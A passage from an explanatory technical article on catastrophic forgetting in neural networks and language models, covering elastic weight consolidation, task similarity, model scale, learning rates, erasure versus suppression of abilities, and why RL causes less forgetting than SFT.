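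Another remedy is to give each task its own parameters. In the two-weight example, the original weights could stay frozen at (0.5, 0.5) while training on task B produces an addition of (−0.5, 0). The network uses the addition only for B, so its output on A can't change. A LoRA adapter works like this if the developer attaches it for some requests and removes it for others. But someone has to decide which parameters each request needs, and neither set suits a request that calls for both skills. The tasks also can't improve one another through weights they don't share.

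### Elastic weight consolidation

A developer may have neither the old data nor a reliable way of separating tasks. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed a method for this situation, elastic weight consolidation (EWC). It lets the network change during new training but makes it costly to change the weights that the old task depended on most. The loss is

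$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{EWC}}(w) = \mathcal{L}_B(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i\,(w_i - w^A_i)^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_B$ is the loss on the new task, $w^A_i$ is the value of weight $i$ after training on the old task, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task matters. $F_i$ is the Fisher information for that weight, which estimates how strongly the network's predictions on the old task depend on it. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that pulls each weight back toward its old value and is stiffer for more important weights.

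The formula comes from treating training as a search for the most probable weights given the data. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}_A, \mathcal{D}_B) \propto p(\mathcal{D}_B \mid w)\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D}_A)$$

where $\mathcal{D}_A$ and $\mathcal{D}_B$ are the data for the two tasks and $\propto$ means "is proportional to". Everything the network needs to remember about task A is therefore in $p(w \mid \mathcal{D}_A)$, the distribution of probable weights after seeing A's data. Nobody can compute that distribution exactly for a large network. EWC approximates it with a bell curve around the old weights, and the Fisher information determines how narrow the curve is for each weight.

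EWC also leaves out interactions between weights. The full Fisher matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, or a trillion entries for a network with a million weights. EWC keeps only the diagonal, which has one entry per weight.

The two-weight network shows what this leaves out. If the loss on each task is half the squared error, the loss on A is $\frac{1}{2}(w_1 + w_2 - 1)^2$, and all four entries of its matrix are 1. The diagonal entries mean that changing either weight alone damages A. The other two entries mean that raising one weight can make up for lowering the other, and EWC discards them. With $\lambda = 1$, it minimises

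$$\tfrac{1}{2}w_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 - 0.5)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(w_2 - 0.5)^2$$

Task B pulls $w_1$ towards 0 and the penalty pulls it towards 0.5 with equal strength, so it settles at 0.25, while $w_2$ stays at 0.5. With the full matrix, the penalty becomes $\frac{1}{2}(w_1 + w_2 - 1)^2$, which is the original loss on A, so the network can move to (0, 1) without any penalty.

| Training on task B | Final weights | Output on A (should be 1) | Output on B (should be 0) |
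|---|---|---|---|
| B alone | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| A and B interleaved | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| EWC with the diagonal | (0.25, 0.5) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| EWC with the full matrix | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |

The diagonal version therefore solves neither task, and changing $\lambda$ doesn't help. At $\lambda = 9$, the output on A improves to 0.95, but the output on B worsens to 0.45. The full matrix works perfectly here only because the loss is quadratic in the weights. In a real network, the penalty would become less accurate as the weights moved further from their old values.

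This example is unusually hard for EWC because both weights matter equally to A, leaving no unimportant weight to change. Large networks have far more ways to change their weights without losing an earlier task. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained one on a series of handwritten-digit tasks, each with the pixels scrambled in a different fixed way. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. A penalty that protected every weight equally preserved performance on the first task much better, but prevented the network from learning the second properly. With EWC, the network learned new tasks and still did well on the old ones.

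They also trained agents on sets of ten Atari games, with a score of 1 for each game played at human level or better. Agents trained without EWC never learned more than one game and had total scores below 1, while agents trained with it learned several. The EWC agents also stored recent experience from each game and had a few parameters specific to each game, so the penalty wasn't their only protection against forgetting. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the digit experiments in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* and added a version with rotated images. EWC again reduced forgetting significantly, but the networks learned the new tasks slightly less efficiently.

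Replay and EWC can protect a network in a similar way, though they look very different. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) trained image classifiers to recognise five kinds of object and then five others. Forgetting came mainly from changes in the layers nearest the output. Resetting those layers to their earlier values restored much of the accuracy on the first task, whereas resetting the layers nearest the input helped far less. Both methods worked mainly by keeping the layers near the output from changing.

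Replay was much more effective than EWC in this kind of test. Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) recall in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* that the image classifier ResNet18 had lost nearly 40% in accuracy on the first task without a remedy, 20% with EWC and 5% with replay.

### How similar the tasks are

Task B causes forgetting because its input partly overlaps with A's and the current weights give the wrong output for it. Suppose that, instead of B, the two-weight network learns to output 0.6 for the input (1, −1). Training raises $w_1$ and lowers $w_2$ by the same amount until the weights are (0.8, 0.2). The output on A is still 1 because the two inputs are at right angles. More practice at A would not make the network forget it either. The (1, −1) example suggests that a network does not always forget most when the new task is least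 like the old one.

In their 2020 paper, Ramasesh and colleagues make the same argument for a larger network. They assume that the second task changes only the final layer, so the features that this layer receives stay fixed. One training step then changes the output on an old example $x$ by

$$\Delta f(x) = -\eta \sum_{x'} \Theta(x, x')\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x')}$$

where the sum runs over the new examples $x'$, $\eta$ is the step size and $\Theta(x, x')$ measures how much the features of the two examples overlap. If there is no overlap, the old output doesn't change. If the old and new tasks are identical, the overlap is large but there is little error left to correct. Forgetting should therefore be worst somewhere in between.

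Their first experiments seemed to contradict each other. A network that had learned to distinguish two kinds of object forgot less when it next learned two more kinds of object than when it learned two kinds of animal. But after a network had learned two kinds of object and two kinds of animal together, learning more objects damaged its knowledge of objects more than its knowledge of animals. The researchers attribute this to the original task. Training only on objects doesn't teach a network to represent animals differently, so it represents them as moderately similar to objects, and this intermediate similarity leads to more forgetting. If the network has already learned to tell objects from animals, their representations are different enough that learning more of one does less damage to the other.

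To test this more directly, they blended the images and labels of a dissimilar second task with those of the first in varying proportions. Forgetting was worst at intermediate blends. In another experiment, they trained a network on six categories of image, then replaced the foxes, porcupines, hamsters and mice in its training data with possums, raccoons, shrews and squirrels. Of the four unchanged categories, the network forgot large carnivores the most, and that was the only one of the four containing animals.

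Other research before 2025 partly agreed. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews a 2013 study in which the effect of similarity on forgetting varied with the network's activation function, and a 2021 study that also found the most forgetting at intermediate similarity. But these results come from small networks and mostly from image tasks, and the review describes research on the question as limited. It is not yet known whether language models also forget most at intermediate similarity. Zhang and colleagues' results on hidden states fit the part of the theory about overlap, but they concern the spread of misalignment, not the loss of an earlier skill.

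### Larger models and pretraining

In 2020, Ramasesh and colleagues found that larger networks forgot almost as much as smaller ones, even though they had more weights to spare. They widened three kinds of image classifier, increasing the number of parameters roughly tenfold. The wider networks did better on each task, but training on the second task reduced accuracy on the first by about the same percentage as before.

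Ramasesh and colleagues' 2022 experiments gave a very different result for networks pretrained on about 14 million images. The smallest vision transformer, with 5.7 million parameters, lost about 6.5% in accuracy on the first task while learning the second. The largest, with 86.7 million, lost less than 0.5%. The largest model also learned ten tasks in a row with an average loss of 1.8% on each. To make the comparison fair, they tried many learning rates and stopping points for each model, then compared the best accuracy it could reach on the new task for a given accuracy on the old one.

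Larger networks forgot less only if they had been pretrained. Networks trained from scratch forgot about as much whatever their size. Pretrained networks still forgot less when the researchers cut short their training on the first task so that they did no better on it than networks trained from scratch, so better performance on that task doesn't fully explain the difference. Pretraining on even a sixteenth of the images reduced the loss to about 3%. A likely reason size helped is that larger pretrained networks represented different classes with less overlap, which should reduce interference according to the theory from 2020.

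Psychologists had noticed the benefits of pretraining decades earlier. French reports that McRae and Hetherington found catastrophic interference disappeared if a network first trained on a random sample from a domain with a lot of regular structure. New examples from that domain then resembled what the network had already learned. *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, a summary of an early workshop, presents Hetherington's technique as a way to eliminate the problem.

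These results suggested that large language models might hardly forget at all, and Ramasesh and colleagues reported similar effects in a preliminary test on text. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that developers train language models in stages with very different data, from web text to example answers to RL, which would not work if each stage wiped out the last. This is good evidence that forgetting on the scale of the 1989 experiment isn't inevitable. But developers also choose mild settings and mix data to protect earlier abilities, as the essay acknowledges, so their success doesn't show that a large model would resist forgetting without these precautions.

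Experiments have given conflicting results on whether larger models forget less during fine-tuning. In *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025), larger models kept more of their ability to translate between languages that weren't in the fine-tuning data. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, for example, forgot much less than the 0.5-billion-parameter one. In every model, training on about 54 million sentences caused more forgetting than training on about 100,000.

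*The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that larger language models forgot more during fine-tuning, which it says directly contradicts Ramasesh and colleagues. It suggests that larger models may still forget less when training continues on very large datasets, as in further pretraining. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists an earlier study by Luo and colleagues that also found worse forgetting in larger models. *CapTrack* (2026) compared small, medium and large models on many abilities and found no consistent relationship between size and forgetting, although smaller models lost more of their ability to cite sources.

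Some of this disagreement may come from the choice of training settings, since a single learning rate may be mild for one model size and damaging for another. Shenfeld and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the whole range of trade-offs between new and old abilities, as Ramasesh and colleagues had done. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on science questions. The larger models started with better general abilities, but all three sizes showed the same trade-off between learning the new task and keeping those abilities.

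This is the most direct evidence against the idea that size alone prevents forgetting in language models, but the largest model tested was less than five times the size of the smallest, compared with fifteen times for the vision transformers. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) reports a compatible result for Qwen2.5-14B, which still forgot catastrophically under some training settings. With better settings, the model learned about as much of the new task and forgot little or nothing.

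## Whether language models lose abilities or only stop using them

A language model that scores worse on a test after fine-tuning may have lost the ability the test measures (erasure), or it may still have the ability and not use it (suppression). An erased ability would take about as much training to bring back as to teach from scratch. When an ability is suppressed, the weights still support it, but the model's usual answers don't draw on it. A user sees the same wrong answers in both cases, but suppression takes much less training to reverse.

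To tell whether a model has lost an ability or only stopped using it, researchers try to bring the ability back without teaching it. They can reword the prompt, add examples to it, or prefill the answer by writing its opening and letting the model continue. They can also briefly train the model on data unrelated to the ability. A few hundred chats about cooking can't teach calculus, so if a model can do calculus again after training on them, its weights must have still held the ability. A failed attempt is less conclusive, because a different prompt might have worked.

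### Counting what a model has forgotten

The usual measure of forgetting compares a model's average score before and after training, which can hide large losses. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly before fine-tuning. If it then gets 12 of those wrong but gets 12 others right that it used to get wrong, its average stays the same even though it has lost a fifth of its original correct answers.

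*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* therefore compares the answers question by question. It starts with $F$, the share of all questions that a model answered correctly before training and wrongly afterwards. On a multiple-choice test, part of $F$ is luck, since a model that guesses may be right the first time and wrong the second. The expected share of such cases is

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1 - \bar{a}_{\text{pre}}}{k - 1}\,(1 - \bar{a}_{\text{post}})$$

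where $k$ is the number of options and $\bar{a}_{\text{pre}}$ and $\bar{a}_{\text{post}}$ are the average scores before and after. The fraction estimates how many questions the model first got right by luck. With four options, there should be one lucky guess for every three wrong answers, so 40 wrong answers imply about 13 lucky ones. The model gets 40% of questions wrong after training, so about 5 of those 13 should become errors by chance. Subtracting them from the 12 apparent losses leaves about 7 questions that the model really forgot. The correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or picks evenly among all the options. That is crude, because a model can often rule out one or two of them.

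Corrected for guessing, the share of questions Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly was 54.5% before instruction tuning and 55.1% after. This small change combined losses on 10.8% of the questions, which the model had answered correctly before tuning but not after, with gains on 11.4%. In mathematics, it gained 19.3% and lost 7.3%. It lost 20.6% of the general knowledge questions and 25.3% of the "culture" questions, although the culture category has only two tasks, one about sports and one about recommending films.

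The paper compares almost 30 pairs of models in this way on 12 public benchmarks. The table shows one model with 7 or 8 billion parameters for each stage of training.

| Stage of training | Model | Forgotten | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 7.6% | 6.2% |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8.2% | 11.0% |
| Reasoning training of a base model | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 9.3% | 15.4% |
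| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, little data | s1.1-7B | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| The same, with much data on mixed subjects | OpenThinker3-7B | 8.4% | 9.7% |
| The same, with much data on programming | Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | 17.7% | 6.7% |

Apart from the model trained on programming solutions, these models forgot roughly 8–9% of the questions, and most gained more than they forgot. The paper describes this forgetting as low to moderate, in contrast to the heavy forgetting that earlier research found in models trained on a series of separate tasks. Larger models usually forgot less. The s1.1 models, for instance, forgot 7.7% at 7 billion parameters, 5.3% at 14 billion and 3.9% at 32 billion. Results varied most when developers trained instruction-tuned models on large reasoning datasets, and no single factor explained the differences.

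Some of the losses were clearly suppression. The Nemotron models often replied with a number when the test required the letter of an option, or put the answer inside Python code where the grading program couldn't easily find it. Models further pretrained on code also seemed to forget a lot when given a bare question in a chat format, but much less when the prompt included worked examples of the expected format. The paper acknowledges that its count of forgotten questions doesn't distinguish facts a model has lost from facts it no longer states in the required form.

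*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports much larger losses: SFT lowered general capability scores by 33.2 percentage points on average. These tests include instruction-following, which fine-tuning seems to damage more easily than knowledge. In one example, a model's mathematical accuracy rose from 40.6% to 65.0%, but it stopped following the format specified in the prompt. So how much forgetting researchers find depends a good deal on whether they test knowledge or instruction-following.

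### Misjudging the task

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) offered an early explanation for suppression in language models, arguing that fine-tuning changes which task the model infers from a prompt. Their evidence was that a different prompt could restore abilities that seemed lost. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting* summarises their paper as showing that fine-tuning skews this inference and doesn't erase the model's capabilities.

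A hypothetical calculation shows why rewording a prompt could help. Suppose a prompt lists some film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, and ends with an unlabelled one. The model could treat this as a labelling task or as a request to discuss the last review. If the prompt fits labelling three times as well as it fits discussion, and the model starts with no preference, the odds are 3 to 1 in favour of labelling. If fine-tuning on chats then makes the model favour discussion 9 to 1 before it reads the prompt, the odds become 3 to 9. The model now usually discusses the review, although it can still label reviews just as well. Rewording the prompt so that it fits labelling 30 times as well as discussion would change the odds to 30 to 9, again in favour of labelling.

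A year later, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tested whether facts survive in the same way. They pretrained a model on facts about 100,000 invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthday and a university, and then taught it to answer questions about them. Next they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

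The researchers then took copies of the model from different points in training, retrained each copy on half of the old questions for one epoch and tested it on the other half. The retraining half didn't contain the answers to the test half, so a model that had lost those facts should have scored close to zero. The copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%. The copy from the end of training on the new people had an accuracy of about 20% on the old questions before retraining, but scored 96% on the test half afterwards. Zheng and colleagues call this *spurious forgetting*, a fall in performance without a matching loss of knowledge.

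This is strong evidence that the model retained the facts, but weaker evidence that it retained the skill of answering the questions, because the retraining used questions of the same type and could have taught that skill again. The researchers also trained Llama 3 8B on eight different tasks in sequence. Accuracy on a task sometimes fell to zero and then rebounded during later training, which is harder to explain as relearning.

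Zheng and colleagues traced the damage largely to the layers nearest the input. Freezing these layers raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, while other methods that didn't use old data reached at most 22%. In Ramasesh and colleagues' image classifiers, the damage came mostly from the layers nearest the output, so which layers are best to protect may depend on the kind of network and the task.

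### A collapse that reverses itself

Retraining a model on old questions does not show what had hidden the facts. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where old facts came back without any retraining on them. The researchers pretrained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on facts about two groups of invented people, A and B. The facts about each group, such as hometowns and employers, used a separate set of possible answers. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers came from B's set.

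The model's recall of group A quickly collapsed. As the model learned the new facts, its recall of group A partly recovered, even though nobody from that group appeared in the training data. Recall then declined again, slowly and permanently. When the new people's answers came from both sets, recall of group A declined slowly without first collapsing.

The explanation starts from the similarity of the prompts. A question about an old person's hometown looks much like one about a new person's, so a training step on the new facts also moves the model's hidden states for the old ones. In a simplified network, Palit and colleagues show that the hidden state $h_a$ of every old fact moves at about the same rate,

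$$\dot{h}_a = -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}$$

where $\alpha$ measures how much the prompts have in common and $\bar{\delta}$ is the average gradient of the loss on the new facts. Early in training, all the new facts call for the same correction, which is to favour the set of answers they come from. The old facts receive that correction too.

Suppose the model is asked for the hometown of someone in group A. It gives the right answer, Leeds, a score of 5. It gives York, from the same set, a score of 3 and Lima, from the other set, a score of 2. If training on the new people adds 4 to the score of every answer in Lima's set, the model will answer Lima. But Leeds still scores higher than York, so the model hasn't lost the information that distinguishes this person from others in the group. Subtracting 4 from the scores in Lima's set would restore the right answer.

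Palit and colleagues did essentially this in the transformer. At each point in training, they averaged the change in scores across the old facts about each attribute and subtracted that average. The collapse disappeared, and only the slow decline remained. The decline came from changes specific to each fact, which accumulated throughout training. In this experiment, then, suppression caused the sudden loss, and something closer to erasure caused the slow one.

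The recovery depends on normalization, which rescales each hidden state to a fixed size. As the shared shift grows, it takes up more of that fixed size and leaves less for the part that identifies each fact. This does no harm to the new facts while the model still gets them wrong. Once the model has learned them individually, the shift starts to interfere with them too, so training reduces it, and the model can recall the old facts again. When the researchers removed normalization from the simplified network, it never recovered the old facts.

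Recovery may be rarer with real fine-tuning data, which are less tidy. Palit and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a small open language model, on two kinds of new facts and tracked well-known facts that it had answered correctly. When the new facts were about invented people with random employers and cities, recall of the old facts collapsed and then recovered. When they were about real products and their manufacturers, recall never recovered. Their explanation is that a product gives some clue to its maker, as a car model suggests a carmaker, so the shared shift remained useful and training did not reverse it. If they are right, patterns that help a model learn new facts faster may also keep the old ones inaccessible.

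Even then, the model hadn't lost most of the old facts. The researchers removed the largest component of the change that fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix, and the model could again recall most of the old facts with both kinds of training data. Removing a random component of the same size made no difference. Removing the largest component also lowered recall of the new facts, but once the model had partly learned them, the edited version still recalled more old facts than an unedited model with the same accuracy on the new ones. These results come from one pretrained model with about a billion parameters, and the two kinds of new facts also differed in other ways.

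### Reasoning in another model's style

Facts are convenient to study because researchers can control which ones a model has seen, but losing the ability to reason through a long problem matters more to most users. Experiments published in May 2026 examined how a model can lose this ability when it trains on another model's answers. The researchers collected answers from one model (the teacher) to everyday prompts from Alpaca, a public chat dataset, and trained a different model (the student) on them with LoRA. They did this for several pairs of models, then gave each student 200 problems from each of four benchmarks.

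The students mostly kept their scores on the instruction-following test IFEval and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test where the answer is a single token. But some became much worse at competition mathematics, especially the harder problems, and the size of the loss varied a lot between pairs. Removing the few mathematics problems from the chat data made no difference, so the students hadn't simply copied bad mathematics.

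Qwen students also got worse after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are stronger models, so imitation of weaker teachers can't fully explain the decline. The damage also didn't depend much on how improbable the student had found the teacher's text. Lists of three-digit numbers from the teacher were harder to predict than its chat answers, but training on them did much less harm.

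To check whether the training had damaged the weights in a general way, as random noise would, the researchers used LoRA to train students on an equal mixture of two kinds of examples. A label in the system prompt marked the student's own style of answer as mode A and the teacher's as mode B. After training, the students were worse at mathematics in mode B but not in mode A. General damage would have affected both modes, so the weights must still have supported the original ability.

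The researchers tentatively conclude that the students had adopted an unfamiliar style of reasoning that they weren't good at using. Qwen models, for example, normally set out their mathematics with headings and typeset formulas, but they stopped after training on chat answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that rarely used such formatting. A model's style matters less in a short answer than in a long derivation, which depends on habits such as breaking a problem into steps and checking the results.

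Their best evidence is how easily the ability returned. They trained the damaged students on a small number of ordinary chat answers that the students had written before learning from the teacher. This usually restored most or all of their mathematical performance quickly. The answers were unrelated to the benchmark problems, so this is a stricter test than Zheng and colleagues' retraining on old questions. They also tried prefilling, in which they began a damaged Qwen model's solution with text from the original Qwen model. Its performance improved much faster than that of a Llama model given the same opening. The text therefore helped Qwen mainly by returning it to its own way of working, and less by supplying part of the solution.

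Two other results fit this explanation. Some Qwen3 models can either reason before answering or answer directly. When researchers trained these models on a teacher's answers with reasoning switched off, the damage was smaller if they switched reasoning on for the test, presumably because the training had included no reasoning text. Inoculation prompting, which here meant showing the student examples of the teacher's answers during training, prevented much of the damage in a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model and a DeepSeek model, but worked less well in Llama-70B and a small Qwen model.

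With up to 64 attempts at each olympiad problem, a damaged Qwen model came closer to the original model's success rate but didn't reach it. Reinforcement learning on olympiad problems restored some student models but not others.

The clearest exception was Llama-70B under full-parameter fine-tuning. LoRA can only add a low-rank change to the weights, so damage from it might be unusually easy to reverse. To check this, the researchers repeated the main tests on the models with fewer than 100 billion parameters, this time training all the weights. Two Qwen models behaved as before, with the damage limited to mode B and a full recovery after training on their own earlier answers. Llama-70B got worse in both modes and recovered only partly. The researchers suggest that it may have had trouble telling its own answers from those of the smaller Llama teacher, but note that this wouldn't explain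 why the damage had stayed in mode B under LoRA. Llama-70B may have lost some of its ability, or a different method might have restored it.

### The size of the training steps

In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on specialised subjects and found that a smaller learning rate greatly reduced the damage to general abilities, while the models did about as well on the subject. They also tried LoRA, averaging model weights, and their own method, which changes how much each token counts in the loss. Their method gave the best balance between subject performance and general abilities, but nothing they tried removed the trade-off completely.

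A model fine-tuned at a low learning rate might forget less only because it has learned less. To control for this, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, compared models at the same SFT loss, meaning that they fitted the training examples equally well. They fine-tuned four base models with about a billion parameters each on chat data, at a range of learning rates, and tested them on six benchmarks of general ability. At the same loss, models trained with higher learning rates did worse on these benchmarks.

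They explain this by measuring how far the model's hidden states rotate away from those of the base model. When they varied the size of an individual step, the rotation grew roughly in proportion to the step, but the reduction in loss grew more slowly. Suppose doubling a step doubles the rotation but reduces the loss by only 1.5 times as much. Reaching a given loss with the larger steps would then rotate the hidden states a third further (2 ÷ 1.5 = 1.33). Small steps therefore reach the same loss while leaving more of the base model's representations in place.

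A larger rotation doesn't prove erasure, and the effect of the learning rate is evidently due in part to suppression. In Palit and colleagues' transformer, a higher learning rate made the temporary collapse deeper, but that part of the decline reversed once the model had learned the new facts. A test at the lowest point of the collapse would have overestimated the lasting damage.

### Long pretraining and full models

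The amount of pretraining also affects a model's abilities after fine-tuning. In 2025, Springer and colleagues reported that longer pretraining produced a better base model, but that after fine-tuning this model had worse general abilities than one with less pretraining. They called this *catastrophic overtraining*. The result contradicts developers' usual expectation that more pretraining helps, and it seems to conflict with evidence from Ramasesh and colleagues that pretraining protects a network from forgetting. However, Ramasesh and colleagues mostly compared pretrained networks with untrained ones, whereas Springer and colleagues compared longer and shorter pretraining.

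Rofin and colleagues argue that the cause is the learning rate during pretraining, not the amount of text. Developers usually lower it towards the end, which lets the model settle into a sharper region, where small changes to the weights have larger effects on the loss. In the simplest form of gradient descent, sharpness tends to rise until it reaches about $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Lowering $\eta$ from 0.01 to 0.005 would raise that limit from 200 to 400. Language models train with more complicated methods, so the formula is only a rough guide for them.

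To estimate sharpness in real models, the researchers added random noise to the weights and measured the KL divergence of the noisy model's predictions from the original model's. In SmolLM3-3B, which had a constant learning rate for most of its pretraining, sharpness stayed flat until the rate began to fall and then rose steeply. Versions of the model from before that point forgot roughly the same amount during fine-tuning, and later versions forgot much more.

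The timing supports their explanation, but they acknowledge that the evidence is correlational. Most of their fine-tuning experiments used models with only 1–3 billion parameters. They recommend the smallest fine-tuning rate that still gives good results on the new task, and pretraining methods that keep the model from becoming too sharp.

Long pretraining could also make a model forget simply because it leaves no spare capacity. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained small models on English and Spanish text and then fine-tuned them on Spanish alone, with a penalty for drifting away from their earlier predictions. Models with spare capacity could improve their Spanish with little forgetting, but models trained until they were nearly full could improve only by losing some of what they knew. This is the strongest argument for real erasure, because no prompt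 can recover information that the weights no longer have room to store.

Limited capacity can't explain Rofin and colleagues' main result, because their models forgot different amounts at different learning rates despite having the same number of parameters. Marek and colleagues also found that low learning rates reduced forgetting when capacity wasn't the limit, although training at those rates took many more steps.

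## Why the source of the training answers affects forgetting

A low learning rate limits forgetting, but two sets of answers to the same prompts can still cause very different amounts of it. Two research groups found at about the same time that RL, in which the model writes its own answers, causes much less forgetting than SFT. Their experiments also suggest that SFT can avoid most of the forgetting if its examples stay close to what the model would have written.

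### The same prompts, trained two ways

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. For each task, the SFT and RL models were trained on the same prompts. The SFT answers came from DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry, and the researchers kept only the correct ones. In RL, an answer received a reward of 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can, then tested whether it could still open and close drawers.

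Mild training settings reduce both learning and forgetting, so a single run of each method would have proved little. The researchers instead trained dozens of models with each method, varying settings such as the learning rate and batch size. They plotted each model's score on the new task against its average score on older ones, including general knowledge, common sense and programming. For each method, they then drew a curve through the best trade-offs, called the Pareto frontier. A model is on this frontier if no other model trained with the same method scores higher on one axis without scoring lower on the other.

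As the RL models improved at the new task, their scores on the older tasks hardly changed. The SFT models could reach similar scores on the new task, but only by getting worse at the older tasks. In mathematics, even small gains came with a sharp loss. In chemistry and tool use, the loss was moderate at first but became steep as accuracy on the new task rose.

### Distance from the starting model

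Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting regardless of the training method. The best predictor they found was the KL divergence between the starting model and the fine-tuned model, with the starting model as the first argument, averaged over prompts from the new task. A developer can measure this during training without data from the old tasks, which may be too numerous to list for a general-purpose model.

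Hundreds of RL runs on a language model would have cost too much, so the researchers ran a toy version with a small network. They trained it on pictures of handwritten digits and of clothes, then on the digits alone, to tell even from odd. Any even digit counted as a correct label for a picture of an even digit, and likewise for odd digits, so many different labellings were correct. One SFT dataset labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another labelled each even digit either 0 or 4 at random, and each odd digit either 1 or 5. In RL, the network could settle on any labels with the right parity.

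The researchers measured forgetting by how much worse the network became at recognising clothes. They collected about 500 results per method, and all of them fell along a single curve when plotted against the divergence. A quadratic curve accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. The reverse divergence, with the trained model first, accounted for 93%. Changes in the weights accounted for 34–58%, depending on the measure, and changes in the network's internal activations for 52–55%. For the language models, the divergence accounted for less of the variation, 71%, which the researchers attribute to noise in their estimates.

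### Three possible answers

Two models trained from the same starting point can both learn to always answer correctly, yet end up at different distances from the original model. Suppose a question has two correct answers, and the original model gives answer A with probability 0.20, answer B with probability 0.05, and wrong answers with probability 0.75.

If the model learns only from its own correct answers, the wrong ones drop out and the rest keep their proportions. A rises to 0.20 ÷ 0.25 = 0.8 and B to 0.2. With the trained model first, the divergence from the start is

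$$0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.20} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.05} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$$

If the model instead imitates a teacher who always writes B, the divergence is

$$1 \times \ln\frac{1}{0.05} = \ln 20 \approx 3.00$$

Both versions answer correctly every time, but the second has moved more than twice as far. No version that is always correct can have a divergence below ln 4, or about 1.39, because the model began with only a quarter of its probability on correct answers. Training on a teacher that always wrote A would produce a divergence of ln 5, or about 1.61, close to the minimum. By this measure, imitating another model moves the student much further than necessary only when that model writes things the student would rarely have written.

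This calculation puts the trained model first in the divergence, as Shenfeld and colleagues do in their theory. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward ends at whichever always-correct model has the smallest such divergence. Neural networks don't satisfy one of those assumptions, so the proof explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee the result.

Their experiments, however, measure the divergence with the starting model first. In that direction, both divergences in the example are infinite, because the starting model sometimes gave wrong answers and the trained ones never do. Real models give every answer some probability. If each trained version still gave wrong answers 1% of the time, and the teacher's student also gave A 1% of the time, the divergence would be 2.89 for the model that learned from its own answers and 3.69 for the teacher's student.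 The model that learned from its own answers is therefore closer to the starting model in both directions.

### Whether RL itself is needed

Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether RL protects old abilities for some reason other than distance. For each picture in the toy task, they calculated the mixture of correct labels closest to the original network's predictions, then ran ordinary SFT on labels drawn from those mixtures. The network forgot even less than it had under RL. SFT on data from an RL-trained model also matched RL's trade-off between learning and forgetting.

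Unlike SFT, RL also makes incorrect answers less likely, which might have protected the old abilities. The researchers tested this with two hybrids on the chemistry task. The first trained only on correct answers sampled from the current model, so it did not train against incorrect ones, and it behaved like RL. The second, a method called SimPO, used correct and incorrect answers from outside the model and made the incorrect ones less likely, but it behaved like SFT. The first hybrid is itself a kind of SFT in which the current model keeps generating new training answers.

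These controls make a good case that the choice of training answers matters more than the algorithm. But the most direct control, which uses calculated labels, was run only on a tiny network, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why a large shift on the new task damages old abilities. Part of the reason may be that another model's answers contain more tokens to which the model being trained assigns low probability, and SFT makes its largest updates on those tokens.

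### Own answers that have gone stale

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) compared the methods on four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The new task was instruction-following, general knowledge or the number game Countdown. To measure forgetting, they tested each model on the tasks it hadn't trained on, along with mathematics and two sets of safety prompts. The SFT answers came from the larger Llama 3.3 70B. The table gives changes in percentage points for the two larger models. A negative loss means a slight improvement.

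| Model and new task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | RL: gain | RL: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
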